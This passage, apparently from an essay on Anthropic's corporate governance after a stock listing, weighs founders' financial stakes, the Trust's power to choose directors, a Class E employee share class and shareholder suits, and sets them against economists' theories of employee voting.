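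A founder who owns about 1.4% of Anthropic would bear only $700,000 of a $50 million theft from the company, or $140,000 after giving away 80% of their shares. The board could still dismiss a dishonest chief executive, but the trustees who choose most of the board have no money at stake, and the directors they choose have little. Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, held 9,410 shares before the listing. On those shares, the theft would cost him about $28, although a charitable fund he set up had expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of stock.

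Outside shareholders have one power that founders can't outvote. Now that Anthropic is listed, shareholders who together hold at least $2 million of its stock can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit with the public benefit. At the offering price that is about 24,100 shares, so two engineers with $1.5 million of vested stock each could bring a case together. They would probably lose, as MPower's shareholders did, but they could learn more from documents disclosed in the lawsuit than they ever will from Class E.

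People who want an independent trust to choose the board have the most reason to dislike this design. Fama and Jensen wanted different people to make decisions and to check them, but here the people the Trust checks can remove that check with their employees' help. Large investors seem to have lost any power to do the same. That is some consolation, because a fund hoping to raise the share price by removing the Trust would have opposed it more predictably than staff who chose to work for a company with a Trust.

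Class E offers nothing specific to supporters of a board seat for safety staff. Sixty testers among 5,300 employees make up about 1% of the workforce, and their share of Class E would depend on what they had pledged. Class E also doesn't let employees add anyone to the board's safety and risk committee. An engineer whose test result had been suppressed would still need a colleague, a reporting channel or a trustee to bring it to the board.

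Employee directors would have had regular access to that board and a vote on its decisions. Ferreras's second chamber could have blocked a release, a merger or the appointment of a chief executive. As far as anyone has confirmed, Class E gives employees a say only when the founders want to overrule the Trust. It is still a counterexample to Jensen and Meckling's claim that companies never give employees votes unless the law requires it. But it fits well with Freeman and Lazear's prediction that owners would refuse any power that let employees claim a larger share of the company's surplus, because employees can't use the vote directly to raise their pay and it costs shareholders nothing in an ordinary year. If the founders ever need the vote, though, employees will have something to bargain with, and the founders also decide what they earn.
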